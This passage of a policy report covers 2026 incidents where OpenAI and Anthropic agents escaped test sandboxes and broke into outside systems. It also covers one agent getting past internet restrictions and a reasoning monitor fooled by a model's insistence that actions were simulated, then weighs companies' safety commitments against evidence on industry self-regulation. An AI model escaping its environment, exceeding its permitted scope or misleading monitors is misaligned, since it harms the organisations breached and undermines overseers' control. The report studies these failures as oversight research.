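OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, and Anthropic paused some of its own for several weeks (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI also restricted access to the research model behind the breach and moved staff to security and safety. On 26 August it said that its largest planned training run was still on hold, but it restarted the run two days later and began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. These pauses were significant for a fast-moving industry, but too short for the companies to have established why the models behaved as they did. Anthropic was still investigating its cases when it resumed most of its training.

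The lasting changes are mostly to monitoring. OpenAI now requires monitors on all tests and training in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use software tools. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under the old rules, on-call staff saw the June alert and let the test continue, so OpenAI is right to make staff justify continuing. The 30-minute limit seems short enough to make a difference, since the agents in July took a few hours to form a group of 50.

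OpenAI says that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. But OpenAI had used the incident to improve the monitors' ability to spot this kind of behaviour, so its claim is weaker evidence that they would catch the next incident, which may look different.

Anthropic stopped outside cyber tests of unreleased models and briefly stopped its own. It then added a system that blocks an agent's attempt to leave a test, ends the task and alerts a person. It also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow new rules:

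- isolate the test from the internet by default, and check this before every test;
- confirm that each task can be solved;
- tell the model what it may and may not attack;
- monitor the model throughout and stop it if it leaves the permitted area.

These are basic precautions, so it is surprising that Anthropic and its partner had not already taken them. Anthropic says it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. When that configuration was wrong, almost nothing else prevented the model from reaching an outsider's database.

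Anthropic's results also show how monitoring can fail. The new blocking system reliably caught the behaviour seen in the incidents, but a separate monitor that reviews a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because Claude's insistence that everything was simulated convinced the monitor too. In a simulated copy of that case, newer models took a severely harmful action about 30% of the time, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5, so they still need an environment they cannot leave.

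### What happened again in September

OpenAI's new controls did not prevent another escape. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past OpenAI's internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI stopped the run and paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites.

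Later that month, Reuters carried a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits OpenAI had set for it. The decision is the best evidence that the summer's events changed OpenAI's conduct, since holding back a finished product means giving up sales. But OpenAI continued to build stronger models, and the UK institute had tested GPT-6.2 Astra by the start of December.

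The September escape seems to have done far less damage than July's, and OpenAI disclosed it within about five days. That is an improvement, but one incident cannot show how much of it came from better monitoring and how much from luck.

### Responsible disclosure, or correction after the harm?

In their defence, the companies disclosed a great deal without being ordered to. Anthropic has the stronger case. The first victims it contacted had noticed nothing, so it could probably have kept quiet for some time. Instead, it told them, published its findings and later corrected its account in ways that made its models look worse. It also gave METR an initial eight weeks of wide access to transcripts and staff, compared with six days at OpenAI. But OpenAI did let outsiders read its models' raw reasoning, which companies normally keep secret.

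OpenAI's admission is weaker evidence of candour. It came five days after Hugging Face announced the breach, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted. Hugging Face had already gone to the police, so OpenAI could reasonably expect investigators to trace the attack to it. OpenAI took another five weeks to give the fuller account. Fortune (2026) reported that, in the meantime, AI executives demanded more details and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions. Some of that delay is understandable because the company was still working out what had happened and outside researchers were checking part of it.

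Critics have the better argument about prevention. OpenAI had at least two warnings before the breach, one of them about six weeks earlier. US Representative Greg Casar wrote to Anthropic that nothing in its reply to his questions suggested its own systems would ever have caught its incidents. Casar (2026) also complained that the company had not said whether it could now confirm that there were only three incidents (there turned out to be a fourth), or whether anyone there or at Irregular had noticed unusual activity before 23 July.

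Both readings are largely right, because they concern different stages. The companies were fairly open about break-ins once they knew of them, but they did little to detect them. Each discovery also depended on someone else. The victim caught OpenAI's agents before OpenAI did. Anthropic began looking because of OpenAI, and Anthropic found the January break-in only because it had agreed to let METR see its records.

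## Do AI companies keep their voluntary commitments?

AI companies have mostly kept the promises they could fulfil by publishing something, though some published late and a few never did. Outsiders still cannot tell whether most companies have kept their promise to protect model weights. Several companies have weakened their most demanding promises.

### Scoring the White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough check so far of the eight commitments that 16 companies made to the White House from July 2023 onwards. It divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on their wording. A company earned a point for each indicator that its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed it had met. Leaks and press reports did not count, so each company controlled the evidence used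 to score it.

Two of the researchers separately judged 16 companies on 30 indicators and agreed on 363 of the 480 decisions, or 76%. That is not very high, since they would have agreed on about half by chance. The researchers attributed much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments. For example, the companies promised to work on "protecting children" without saying what that involved or how much would be enough.

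Wang and colleagues report an average score of 52% in the published version and 53% in the text of a preprint. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed a year after the first companies and had only about five months to publish anything.

| Commitment | Average score | Companies at zero |
|---|---|---|
| Label AI-generated audio and images | 92% | 1 |
| Report publicly on models' abilities and limits | 64% | 0 |
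| Research risks to society | 55% | 0 |
| Share information about risks | 53% | 0 |
| Test models for dangerous behaviour before release | 35% | 6 |
| Help to address society's greatest challenges | 35% | 5 |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% | 8 |
| Protect unreleased model weights | 17% | 11 |

The two security commitments have the lowest scores. The labelling score is somewhat inflated because the researchers gave full marks to companies whose models produce no audio or images, but the eight companies whose models do produce them averaged 84%.

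### What a score of zero means

Amazon's score for protecting model weights is a useful example of how the researchers worked. They asked three questions about Nova, Amazon's main family of models:

- Does the company keep the weights in a suitably secure environment? Amazon had described how it protects weights on its cloud servers, so it got 1 point.
- Does it have a programme to detect insider threats? The researchers found no evidence of one that covered Nova, so it got 0.
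- Does it limit access to staff who need it? They found no evidence of this either, so it got 0.

Amazon scored one point out of three, or 33%. A company of its size probably has some programme for catching disloyal employees, but the researchers did not award points for assumed practices.

A zero therefore means the researchers found too little public evidence, and a company that scored zero may still have kept its promise. The companies had promised the White House to protect their weights, but not to tell the public how. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required them to publish anything.

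Companies also have a better reason to stay silent about security than about most subjects, because details can help attackers. But OpenAI and Microsoft both said they had a secure environment for their models and controls on access, and Anthropic said it had an insider-risk programme. None of these statements would help a thief much, so other companies could probably have made similar ones without harm.

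The 17% average depends partly on Palantir's score. Wang and colleagues name Palantir among the 11 companies at zero, but their detailed table gives it all three points. The average is 16.7% if Palantir scored zero and 22.9% if it scored 100%, which would leave ten companies at zero. Protecting weights has the lowest average in either case.

Some of the zeros are also weak evidence of a broken promise, because the company had little to protect. The researchers acknowledge that some signatories hardly develop their own models. Meta scored zero, but the promise covered only unreleased weights, and Meta had published the weights of its main Llama models.

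Secrecy cannot explain the low score for rewarding outside reports, because bounties have to be public to work. But the scoring was stricter than the promise, which let companies either start a new scheme or extend an existing bug bounty to AI. The researchers treated these as two separate indicators, so Adobe scored only 50% even though it had kept the promise by adding its image generator, Firefly, to its existing bounty. By the promise's own wording, eight of the 16 companies had kept it.

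The other eight companies had not shown that they kept the commitment, even if they believed they had. Salesforce, for example, said its bug bounty encouraged outside reports, but did not say that the bounty covered its AI systems. A company's statement that it has kept a promise is weak evidence when the company also decides what the promise means.

### Does joining an industry group help?

The six highest-scoring companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for the safe development of advanced AI. They averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. The forum publishes guidance on safety frameworks, so it may well have helped its members keep their promises, though the scores do not establish this.

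Part of the gap comes from the scoring. Amazon earned two points just by belonging to the forum, one for sharing information with other companies and one for joining a body that shares information about risks. Without those points, it would have scored 60% instead of 67%. But the effect is small, because the members' average would still be about 68% if every member lost two points.

More importantly, the members probably differed from the other companies before they joined. They include some of the richest developers of advanced models, which can afford staff to do the work and write about it. All six were also among the first seven companies to sign the commitments. The seventh, Inflection, did not join the forum and scored 37%, but a single small company is a weak basis for comparison.

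A better test would compare each company's scores before and after it joined. This was possible in principle for Amazon and Meta, which joined in May 2024, but the researchers scored every company only once.

The study cannot show how much the White House commitments changed what companies did, because nobody scored the companies in June 2023, before the first of them signed. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies should publish a report six months after making such commitments, saying what they did to meet each one and what they would have done anyway.

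### Sending trial reports

AI companies promised the American or British government that they would have suitable ways to report both conventional security flaws and "model vulnerabilities", such as a trick that makes a model ignore its safety training. In February 2024, a reviewer working in a personal capacity sent the companies trial reports to check whether anyone read them.

Most companies did badly. A company that listed an email address and answered the messages it received would have earned 17 points, enough to rank in the top five. The companies handled security flaws better than model vulnerabilities, perhaps because they had been receiving reports of security flaws for much longer. Companies that used one process for both kinds of problem also did better.

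The difficulty of the task is unlikely to explain the poor results. The reviewer found every company's press contact within minutes, and each was an ordinary email address.

Google and Nvidia got perfect scores when a reviewer tested whether outside reports of flaws reached the company. Ten months later, Nvidia scored zero for rewarding such reports in Wang and colleagues' study, which looked for a bounty that covered AI. The results are compatible because a company can receive reports without offering a bounty for them. Someone who wants a serious flaw fixed may care more about having a working contact address than about being paid.

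The test was small and is now old, and trial reports cannot show whether a company would fix a real flaw. But the test measured companies' conduct directly, which a review of their documents cannot do, and it would be cheap for anyone to repeat.

### Who met the Seoul deadline?

Under the Seoul commitments of May 2024, each company had to publish a safety framework by February 2025. Ten of the 16 original signatories had done so by December 2025, according to the list in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices. Inflection, Mistral, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates had published no framework.

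Four more companies signed later. Of these, Magic and Nvidia had published frameworks by then, but 01.AI and Minimax had not.

In June 2026, 16 months after the deadline, Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no framework, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Mistral nonetheless signed the Paris call in November.

Even so, the Seoul deadline is some of the better evidence that a voluntary pledge can change what companies do. METR's first comparison of these policies covered three companies in August 2024, and *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covered 12 by December 2025. More than half of the 12 announced their frameworks in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). Not all of this increase can be credited to the pledge, because the European Union and California were introducing rules about such frameworks in the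 same period.

A company can have a framework and still promise little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 documents against 65 criteria adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. The researchers note that low scores may be natural in such a young field. The scores cover only what the companies wrote, so a company could follow its framework perfectly and still score poorly.

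### The latest grades

For the 2026 index, a panel of seven experts graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June, before the summer's breaches. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) had announced the previous edition six months earlier. Since that edition, only Meta's grade had risen, and those of OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek had fallen.

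These grades reflect more than whether companies kept their promises. The panel also considered matters such as military work and lawsuits over harm to users. One indicator was whether a company had endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence, which was not part of the White House or Seoul commitments.

The Future of Life Institute says that it cannot assess how much companies invest in protecting model weights, because they rarely disclose it. Its index therefore cannot show whether companies have improved on the 17% they averaged at the end of 2024. The *International AI Safety Report* doesn't show this either. It says that companies have done worst on protecting weights, but it relies on a single study, which appears to be the one by Wang and colleagues.

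The evidence behind the grades includes a new disclosure from OpenAI, which told the institute in the spring of 2026 that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of a serious incident. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that July.

The companies had also promised the White House in 2023 that they would work towards sharing information about risks. In 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed an agreement to tell one another about flaws, threats and dangerous abilities in their models. In February 2026 the forum reported that members had successfully shared such information, but it did not say which members had done so or what they had shared. Outsiders cannot tell from that statement how much information was shared or how often.

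### Promises that companies rewrote

All 12 frameworks in METR's comparison allow later changes, so a company can often change an inconvenient promise instead of breaking it. Anthropic has done this with two important promises.

The first change concerned Anthropic's ASL-3 standard, the protections it had promised for models above a certain level of risk. In May 2025, shortly before first applying the standard, to Claude Opus 4, Anthropic revised its policy so that the standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, such as spies. There is a reasonable case for this, since a narrow standard that a company meets may be worth more than a broad one that it fails. But because of the timing, outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic could have met the original standard.

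The second change, in February 2026, went further. Anthropic had originally promised to pause if a model reached a certain level of dangerous ability before matching safeguards were in place. It dropped that promise and would now only consider a pause, depending partly on what its competitors do.

Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports two explanations from inside Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the dangerous abilities, though he did not think this had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company could not make such commitments alone while its competitors were "blazing ahead".

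Karnofsky is right that a company has a strong reason not to find dangers in its own tests if finding one means it must stop work. But this is at least as good an argument for having someone else run the tests as for dropping the requirement to pause.

Kaplan's explanation is less convincing. A promise to pause matters only when a company has something to lose by pausing. Anthropic already had competitors when it published the policy in 2023, and it made the promise despite the risk of giving the lead to a less careful company.

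Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had argued in July 2024 that companies would easily discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because investors would not tolerate promises that reduced their returns. One of the index's reviewers wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Gallagher thinks the policy failed because it applied to Anthropic alone. Gallagher's article presents the findings of the Midas Project, which campaigns for stricter oversight of AI companies.

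In December 2025, METR counted eight companies whose frameworks set conditions for halting development. According to the Future of Life Institute, four of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) have weakened or abandoned their promises to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this to mean that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had replaced it with anything durable.

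These changes are hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks exceed the company's own thresholds. A company could say it has only redefined its thresholds, and nobody has the authority to decide whether that is consistent with the promise.

A company may still pause after dropping a promise to do so. Anthropic stopped some of its training for several weeks in August 2026, after its models had broken into other organisations' systems. It had removed its pledge to pause six months earlier, so outsiders would have had no promise to hold it to if it had carried on.

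### Disputes over what a promise meant

Companies have also kept to the wording of a promise while interpreting it in their own favour. For example, in February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated "High" for cyber capability. Critics said OpenAI's safety framework required any model with this rating to have safeguards against misalignment, which is when a model acts against its developer's intentions. In its safety report, OpenAI acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

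OpenAI called the wording ambiguous. It said it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that could also work independently over long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure. Two critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, concluded that the wording was clear. The dispute looks more serious in hindsight because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face five months later, though the dispute was not about the models those agents used.

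Google had a similar dispute in the same month. Its framework calls for new safety tests when an update materially improves performance. On 12 February it released a version of Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google told Gallagher's organisation that the earlier model's tests still applied, and later added that it had run more tests, which confirmed that the model was safe to launch. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. Gallagher suspects from the timing that Deep Think was already running on that newer model, which would mean that people used it for seven days before Google published its test results. Google's answers do not confirm this.

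xAI is the clearest case because its framework set a numerical limit. In August 2025 the company said it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later, it released a coding model that scored 71.9%. It argued the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher replies that the risk of losing control may be greater for models that act on their own, as coding agents do. She seems right, particularly after the breaches of 2026. A later xAI model scored 49%, just under the limit.

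Outsiders could identify the problem at xAI within days because the company had set a numerical limit and published the score. Most frameworks give outsiders no such number to check, so a company with vaguer limits could have released the same model without anyone noticing a conflict. It would therefore be unfair to conclude that xAI's promise was worse than the others.

### Letting outside evaluators in

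In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed outside evaluators in their companies. If they do, this could help with many of the problems above, because the evaluators could see evidence that the public cannot.

METR's initial eight weeks of access to Anthropic's transcripts and staff is the kind of arrangement the promise describes. But it is weak evidence that the promise changed anything, because Anthropic was already collecting records for METR in August. METR's six days at OpenAI also came before OpenAI's pledge. Both arrangements began as investigations of past breaches, whereas an embedded evaluator would ideally notice warning signs before a breach.

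The White House accord requires external auditors by 31 December 2026, but they are not a substitute for embedded ones, because an auditor who visits only once a year would satisfy the accord.

The companies' earlier record with outside testers gives some reason for caution. The Future of Life Institute found, from evidence gathered up to June 2026, that almost no company had obtained a genuinely independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI and Google DeepMind paid some of their outside testers, and other companies disclosed little about whether their testers were free to publish their findings. A tester who depends on a company for future work may hesitate to criticise it, though payment alone does not make a tester dishonest.

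When outside evaluators get access to a model matters as much as whether they are independent. OpenAI said that its outside testing finished only after broad use inside the company, and it was the only company in the index to disclose how the two were related. Evaluators who arrive that late would miss much of the danger seen in 2026. If they examined only models intended for customers, they would never have seen the internal research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

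## Have voluntary pledges worked in software and other industries?

Economists have tested several voluntary pledges in other industries. In most of the tests, companies that signed did little or no better than similar companies that didn't. The exceptions are mostly in safety, where self-interest or a powerful regulator also gave companies a reason to do what they had pledged.

### How to estimate a pledge's effect

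Suppose that a group of software firms signs a security pledge, and that the average signer's breaches fall from 10 in the year before to 8 in the year after. The signers could truthfully announce a 20% improvement. But breaches at firms that did not sign fell from 10 to 7 over the same two years, perhaps because everyone got better security tools. If the signers had followed the same path, they would have had 7 breaches, so they did worse by one:

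(8 − 10) − (7 − 10) = +1

Economists call this calculation difference-in-differences. It assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the pledge, which is doubtful when firms choose whether to sign. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, explains that the bias can go either way. The calculation overstates the pledge's effect if the signers would have improved anyway, and understates it if they are struggling firms that joined to learn from others. In the example, attackers may have started targeting the kind of firm that signs pledges.

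One remedy is matching, which compares each signer with a non-signer of similar size, industry and past record. It corrects only for differences that researchers can measure.

Another method is to look for something that made a firm more likely to join but had no effect of its own on the result, known as an instrumental variable. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger give the example of Dow Chemical. If local politicians press Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, Dow has more reason to join an industry programme, and its membership also covers its plant in Louisiana. The Louisiana plant is then in the programme for reasons unrelated to its own pollution, so a later change in that pollution is better evidence of the programme's effect.

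Neither remedy helps much if a pledge also affects firms that don't sign it, for instance because their customers start asking why they haven't.

### Secure by Design

The closest precedent for the AI companies' promises is the Secure by Design pledge, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) launched in May 2024. The first 68 signatories included Amazon Web Services, Cisco, Google and IBM, according to The Fast Mode's *68 Companies Sign Secure by Design Pledge by CISA* (2024). Each company promised to work for a year towards "measurable progress" on seven goals:

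- more use of multifactor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity besides a password;
- fewer default passwords;
- fewer vulnerabilities of certain common types;
- more customers installing patches;
- a published policy on how outsiders can report flaws;
- detailed public records of vulnerabilities;
- better data for customers who are investigating an intrusion.

These goals are much more specific than the 2023 White House promise to invest in cybersecurity, and one covers whether customers install patches.

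The pledge attracted signatories quickly. Recorded Future News counted 248, each with its own one-year deadline, and a CISA official told the outlet that the pledge had "exceeded expectations". CISA's *Secure by Design Progress Reports* collects the companies' own accounts of their progress. Cloudflare wrote about improving its audit logs and reducing a class of vulnerabilities, and Microsoft's entries include a notice telling customers to turn on multifactor authentication by 15 October 2024. ITPro's *Software vendors are flocking to CISA's Secure by Design Pledge* reported that the security company Sophos also published an update.

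This is evidence that some companies did useful work after signing, but it doesn't show that signing caused them to do it. The companies chose what to report, and CISA was judging its own programme. "Measurable progress" is also a low standard, which a company could have met by raising the share of its customers using multifactor authentication from 40% to 41%.

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of signatories with similar companies that did not sign. One would be feasible because there are hundreds of signatories, they started at different times, and many software makers never joined. CVE counts would be a poor measure because signatories promised to publish fuller records, so their totals could rise while their products became safer. The share of customers who have installed a patch 30 days after its release would be a better measure. Many software makers could collect and publish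 this figure without helping attackers.

### Responsible Care and pollution

Researchers know far more about Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's programme. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%, and polls found that most people did not distinguish between chemical companies. In 1989 the industry's main trade association made Responsible Care a condition of membership.

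Members had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required each company to have a programme for reducing waste, for example, but let the company decide how much to cut. Each company assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members but had never expelled one for falling short.

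*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, with the rest of the industry. It used the emissions figures that American law has required plants to report since 1987, weighted each chemical by toxicity, and adjusted for each plant's size and line of business. Companies that joined tended to be dirtier than their peers. After the programme began, non-members sped up their yearly emissions cuts by about 11 percentage points, compared with only about 2 for members.

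Emissions across the whole industry fell by nearly half over the decade, so a before-and-after comparison would have made Responsible Care look successful.

King and Lenox were cautious about saying that membership made companies worse, but more confident that it had not helped. In some of their tests, the members' disadvantage was no longer statistically significant after they accounted for lasting differences between firms. They also suggested that the programme might have affected non-members more, by directing outside pressure at them. If so, comparing members with non-members understates what the programme did for the industry.

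Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, used instrumental variables to account for companies' choice to join. They estimated that members' plants polluted 15.9% more than equivalent plants owned by non-members. Pollution at all plants was falling by about 4% a year, so membership offset about four years of that decline. In their earlier working paper, the average effect was close to zero, with increases of 7 to 9% in a few versions of the analysis. The size of the effect depends heavily on the method, but members did not pollute less in either paper.

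King and Lenox argue that a promise to pollute less could lead to more pollution because membership works like insurance. A company that has an accident can point to the industry code and say it followed accepted practice, and outsiders who can't tell members apart will put less pressure on the worst of them.

### Responsible Care and accidents

The same two economists got the opposite result for accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a 69.3% reduction. When they used matching instead, the estimate was 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Even at that lower rate, preventing accidents would save about $180 million a year.

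One likely reason for the contrast is that companies already had a good incentive to prevent the accidents covered by the code. An explosion can destroy a company's own plant and kill its own staff, whereas most of the harm from pollution falls on other people.

The benefit may not have lasted. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) found no significant reduction in accidents among members between 1995 and 2010. Either the programme had stopped working or the rest of the industry had caught up.

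### Did outside checks help?

Critics had long complained that nobody checked what members did. In 1992 a campaign group telephoned 192 member plants and asked nine questions about policies that the programme required them to make public. Only 58% responded, and 17% of those answered every question. The association introduced reviews by other companies in 1996, but when the group repeated its test in 1998, only a quarter of plants were willing and able to provide the information. From 2005 the association required every member to be certified by an independent auditor every three years.

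*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found that certification under Responsible Care had no detectable effect on emissions, and Li and colleagues found none on accidents. They did cite evidence that certification had cut pollution, but it came from a 2013 draft of the Vidovic study, and the published version does not support it. Earlier, King thought that certification had succeeded. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, he cites a federal report that credited his and Lenox's research with helping Responsible Care to "achieve its promise".

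The auditors certified a company's management system rather than its emissions, which probably explains much of this. A plant can have a written procedure for reducing waste, follow it, pass the audit and still emit as much as before.

The association still reports its results as changes over time. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2024) lists a 45% fall in members' sulphur oxide emissions since 2017 and a 2% rise in hazardous air pollutants, which it links to more plants reporting them. The association deserves credit for publishing the rise, but without figures for non-members, neither number shows what the programme achieved.

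### The 33/50 programme

In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked companies to help cut national releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995. About 1,300 companies agreed, and in return they got publicity and certificates. They faced no penalty for dropping out and did not have to set their own numerical targets. The EPA announced that the country had reached the 50% goal in 1994, a year early.

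But the EPA measured these cuts from 1988, three years before the programme existed. A company that had reduced its releases from 100 tonnes to 60 by 1990 had therefore already beaten the first target when the programme began.

Economists disagree about how much of the reduction the programme caused. An early study found that participants cut their releases significantly, but a later one, cited by Innes and Sam (2008) in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions*, argued that the effect vanished after allowing for changes over time unrelated to participation. Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick*, compared plants that had made their own commitment with other plants at participating companies, and found that commitment made no difference. Bi and Khanna (2012), in *Reassessment of the Impact of the EPA’s Voluntary 33/50 Program*, also used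 plant-level data but found that participants cut releases significantly faster.

The choice of comparison group may explain some of the disagreement. If a chief executive signed up and then told every plant to cut its releases, plants without their own commitment would have improved too, and a comparison within the company would miss the gain. The programme probably reduced releases, but by much less than the half that the EPA announced.

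| Programme and outcome | Years | Sample | Comparison group | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care, toxic emissions | 1987–1996 | 3,606 plants, about 1,500 firms | Non-members, adjusted for size and sector | No benefit, possibly slower progress |
| Responsible Care, toxic emissions | 1988–2001 | 3,278 plants, 1,759 firms | Equivalent plants of non-members | 15.9% more pollution |
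| Responsible Care, accidents | 1988–2001 | 2,963 plants, 1,867 firms | Equivalent plants of non-members | 0.66 to 2.99 fewer accidents per 100 plants a year |
| Outside certification, emissions | 1996–2010 | 821 plants | Non-members, before and after the 2005 rule | None detectable |
| Outside certification, accidents | 1995–2010 | 1,460 plants, 956 firms | Non-members, before and after the 2005 rule | None detectable |
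| 33/50, releases of 17 chemicals | 1991–1995 | 2,034 plants, 197 firms | Plants of participating firms without their own commitment | None detectable |

A smaller programme in Ohio suggests that a regulator's attention can matter more than a company's pledge. In 2007 the state's environmental agency invited 100 of its largest polluters to set voluntary targets, and 44 joined. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Voluntary Programs* (Griffiths, Wheeler and Wolverton, 2016) found that air emissions fell significantly at invited plants, whether or not they joined. A plant that receives an invitation learns that the regulator is watching it. Part of the fall may be due to chance, though, because plants picked for unusually high emissions in one year often emit less later.

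### The nuclear operators' institute

The usual counterexample is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which American nuclear operators set up after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Its teams, which include staff from other operators, inspect and rate members' plants. Joseph Rees, who wrote a book about INPO, judged that it had greatly reduced the risk of accidents. King and Lenox accept his view and use it to explain why Responsible Care did worse.

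They point out that the nuclear industry had fewer companies, so each could see what the others were doing, and that government regulation limited competition between them. INPO also had the Nuclear Regulatory Commission behind it, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO twice passed its own assessment of a member to the commission, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. An operator that ignored INPO's inspectors therefore risked losing all the income from its plant.

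Insurance is often named as a further support. If an insurer charges a plant more after a poor rating, bad practice costs money even without an accident. King and Lenox's comparison does not cover insurance, so it does not show how much this mattered.

The evidence for INPO's success rests mainly on Rees's history of the industry and, unlike the evidence on chemicals, includes no comparison group of non-members. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out that in concentrated industries almost every firm tends to join such a programme at the same time, so its effect is hard to separate from other changes. American reactors might have become safer after Three Mile Island without INPO, because the accident also frightened the operators and their regulator. INPO may well have worked, but a test like those economists ran on Responsible Care might have produced a less favourable result.

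### What carries over to AI companies

Nash observes in a chapter for the US National Academies that trade associations tend to adopt codes of conduct when the public or the government considers their industry unsafe or untrustworthy. The AI industry fitted that description by autumn 2026. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) lists the main ways such codes fail: bad performers join to improve their image, members promise more than they do, and some companies leave the effort to others.

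Chemical companies have a reason to free-ride, because they all gain if the public trusts the industry, but each saves money by letting the others earn that trust. This problem is smaller when there are few companies. Only six AI companies signed the White House accord, so each has a lot to lose from a disaster and only five others to watch. Nuclear operators were in a similar position, but they were not racing one another, whereas an AI company that delays a model for safety reasons can lose customers within weeks. Anthropic gave its competitors' progress as a reason for dropping its promise to pause.

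**Reputation.** Chemical companies shared a bad reputation, which gave the careful ones a reason to improve the careless ones. AI companies have well-known brands, and a customer who loses faith in one can switch to another. This should make each company protect its own reputation, but it weakens the incentive to police rivals, since a rival's scandal may bring in business. Companies can also sign pledges for appearances. Mistral signed the Paris call without having kept its Seoul promise, which at least fits Lenox's worry about who joins.

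**Monitoring.** A law required every sizeable plant to report its emissions, whether or not its owner had joined Responsible Care. Without those reports, economists could not have shown that the programme had disappointed. There is no comparable public record of stolen model weights or of agents that escape from tests. King and Lenox warned that in many industries a study like theirs "would be almost impossible". Relying on voluntary disclosure is risky. Griffiths and colleagues describe a voluntary American register of greenhouse gases whose participants increased their emissions while non-participants reduced theirs.

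The results on certification should also lower expectations of the auditors that the White House accord requires. An auditor who confirms that a company has a procedure for isolating its tests has done roughly what the chemical industry's auditors did, and has not shown that the procedure works. One reason to hope for more from audits of AI companies is that the auditor may be the first outsider to see a company's security. Chemical plants already published their emissions, so certification gave outsiders little new information.

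**Sanctions.** Antitrust law makes it hard for competitors to punish one another, which partly explains why the chemical association was so lenient. INPO avoided this problem by going to the regulator. The American government has some power to stop an AI company, as its export control directive to Anthropic showed, but the published text of the accord doesn't require auditors to tell the government about serious failures they find. Adding that requirement would bring the accord closer to INPO than any other single change, though officials would still need the authority and technical staff to act on the reports.

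King's article lists the threat of regulation, or pressure from campaigners, among the features that effective programmes share. Griffiths and colleagues cite a study of another American programme in which the threat of regulation helped explain reductions by both participants and non-participants. This makes the poor results for other pledges harder to interpret, because if a threat leads signers and non-signers to improve equally, a study comparing them will find no difference.

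AI companies in the United States face a fairly weak threat of federal regulation as long as Trump opposes legislation, though the threat is stronger in places that already have laws. Nuclear operators, by contrast, set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) knowing that a regulator could close their plants.

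## What do binding rules add?

AI companies now have a regulator in Europe, and several American states have passed laws that cover the same matters as the pledges. Companies can be fined for breaking these laws, but most of the laws let each company decide what good security means.

| Law | Main duties | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty | Start | Action so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
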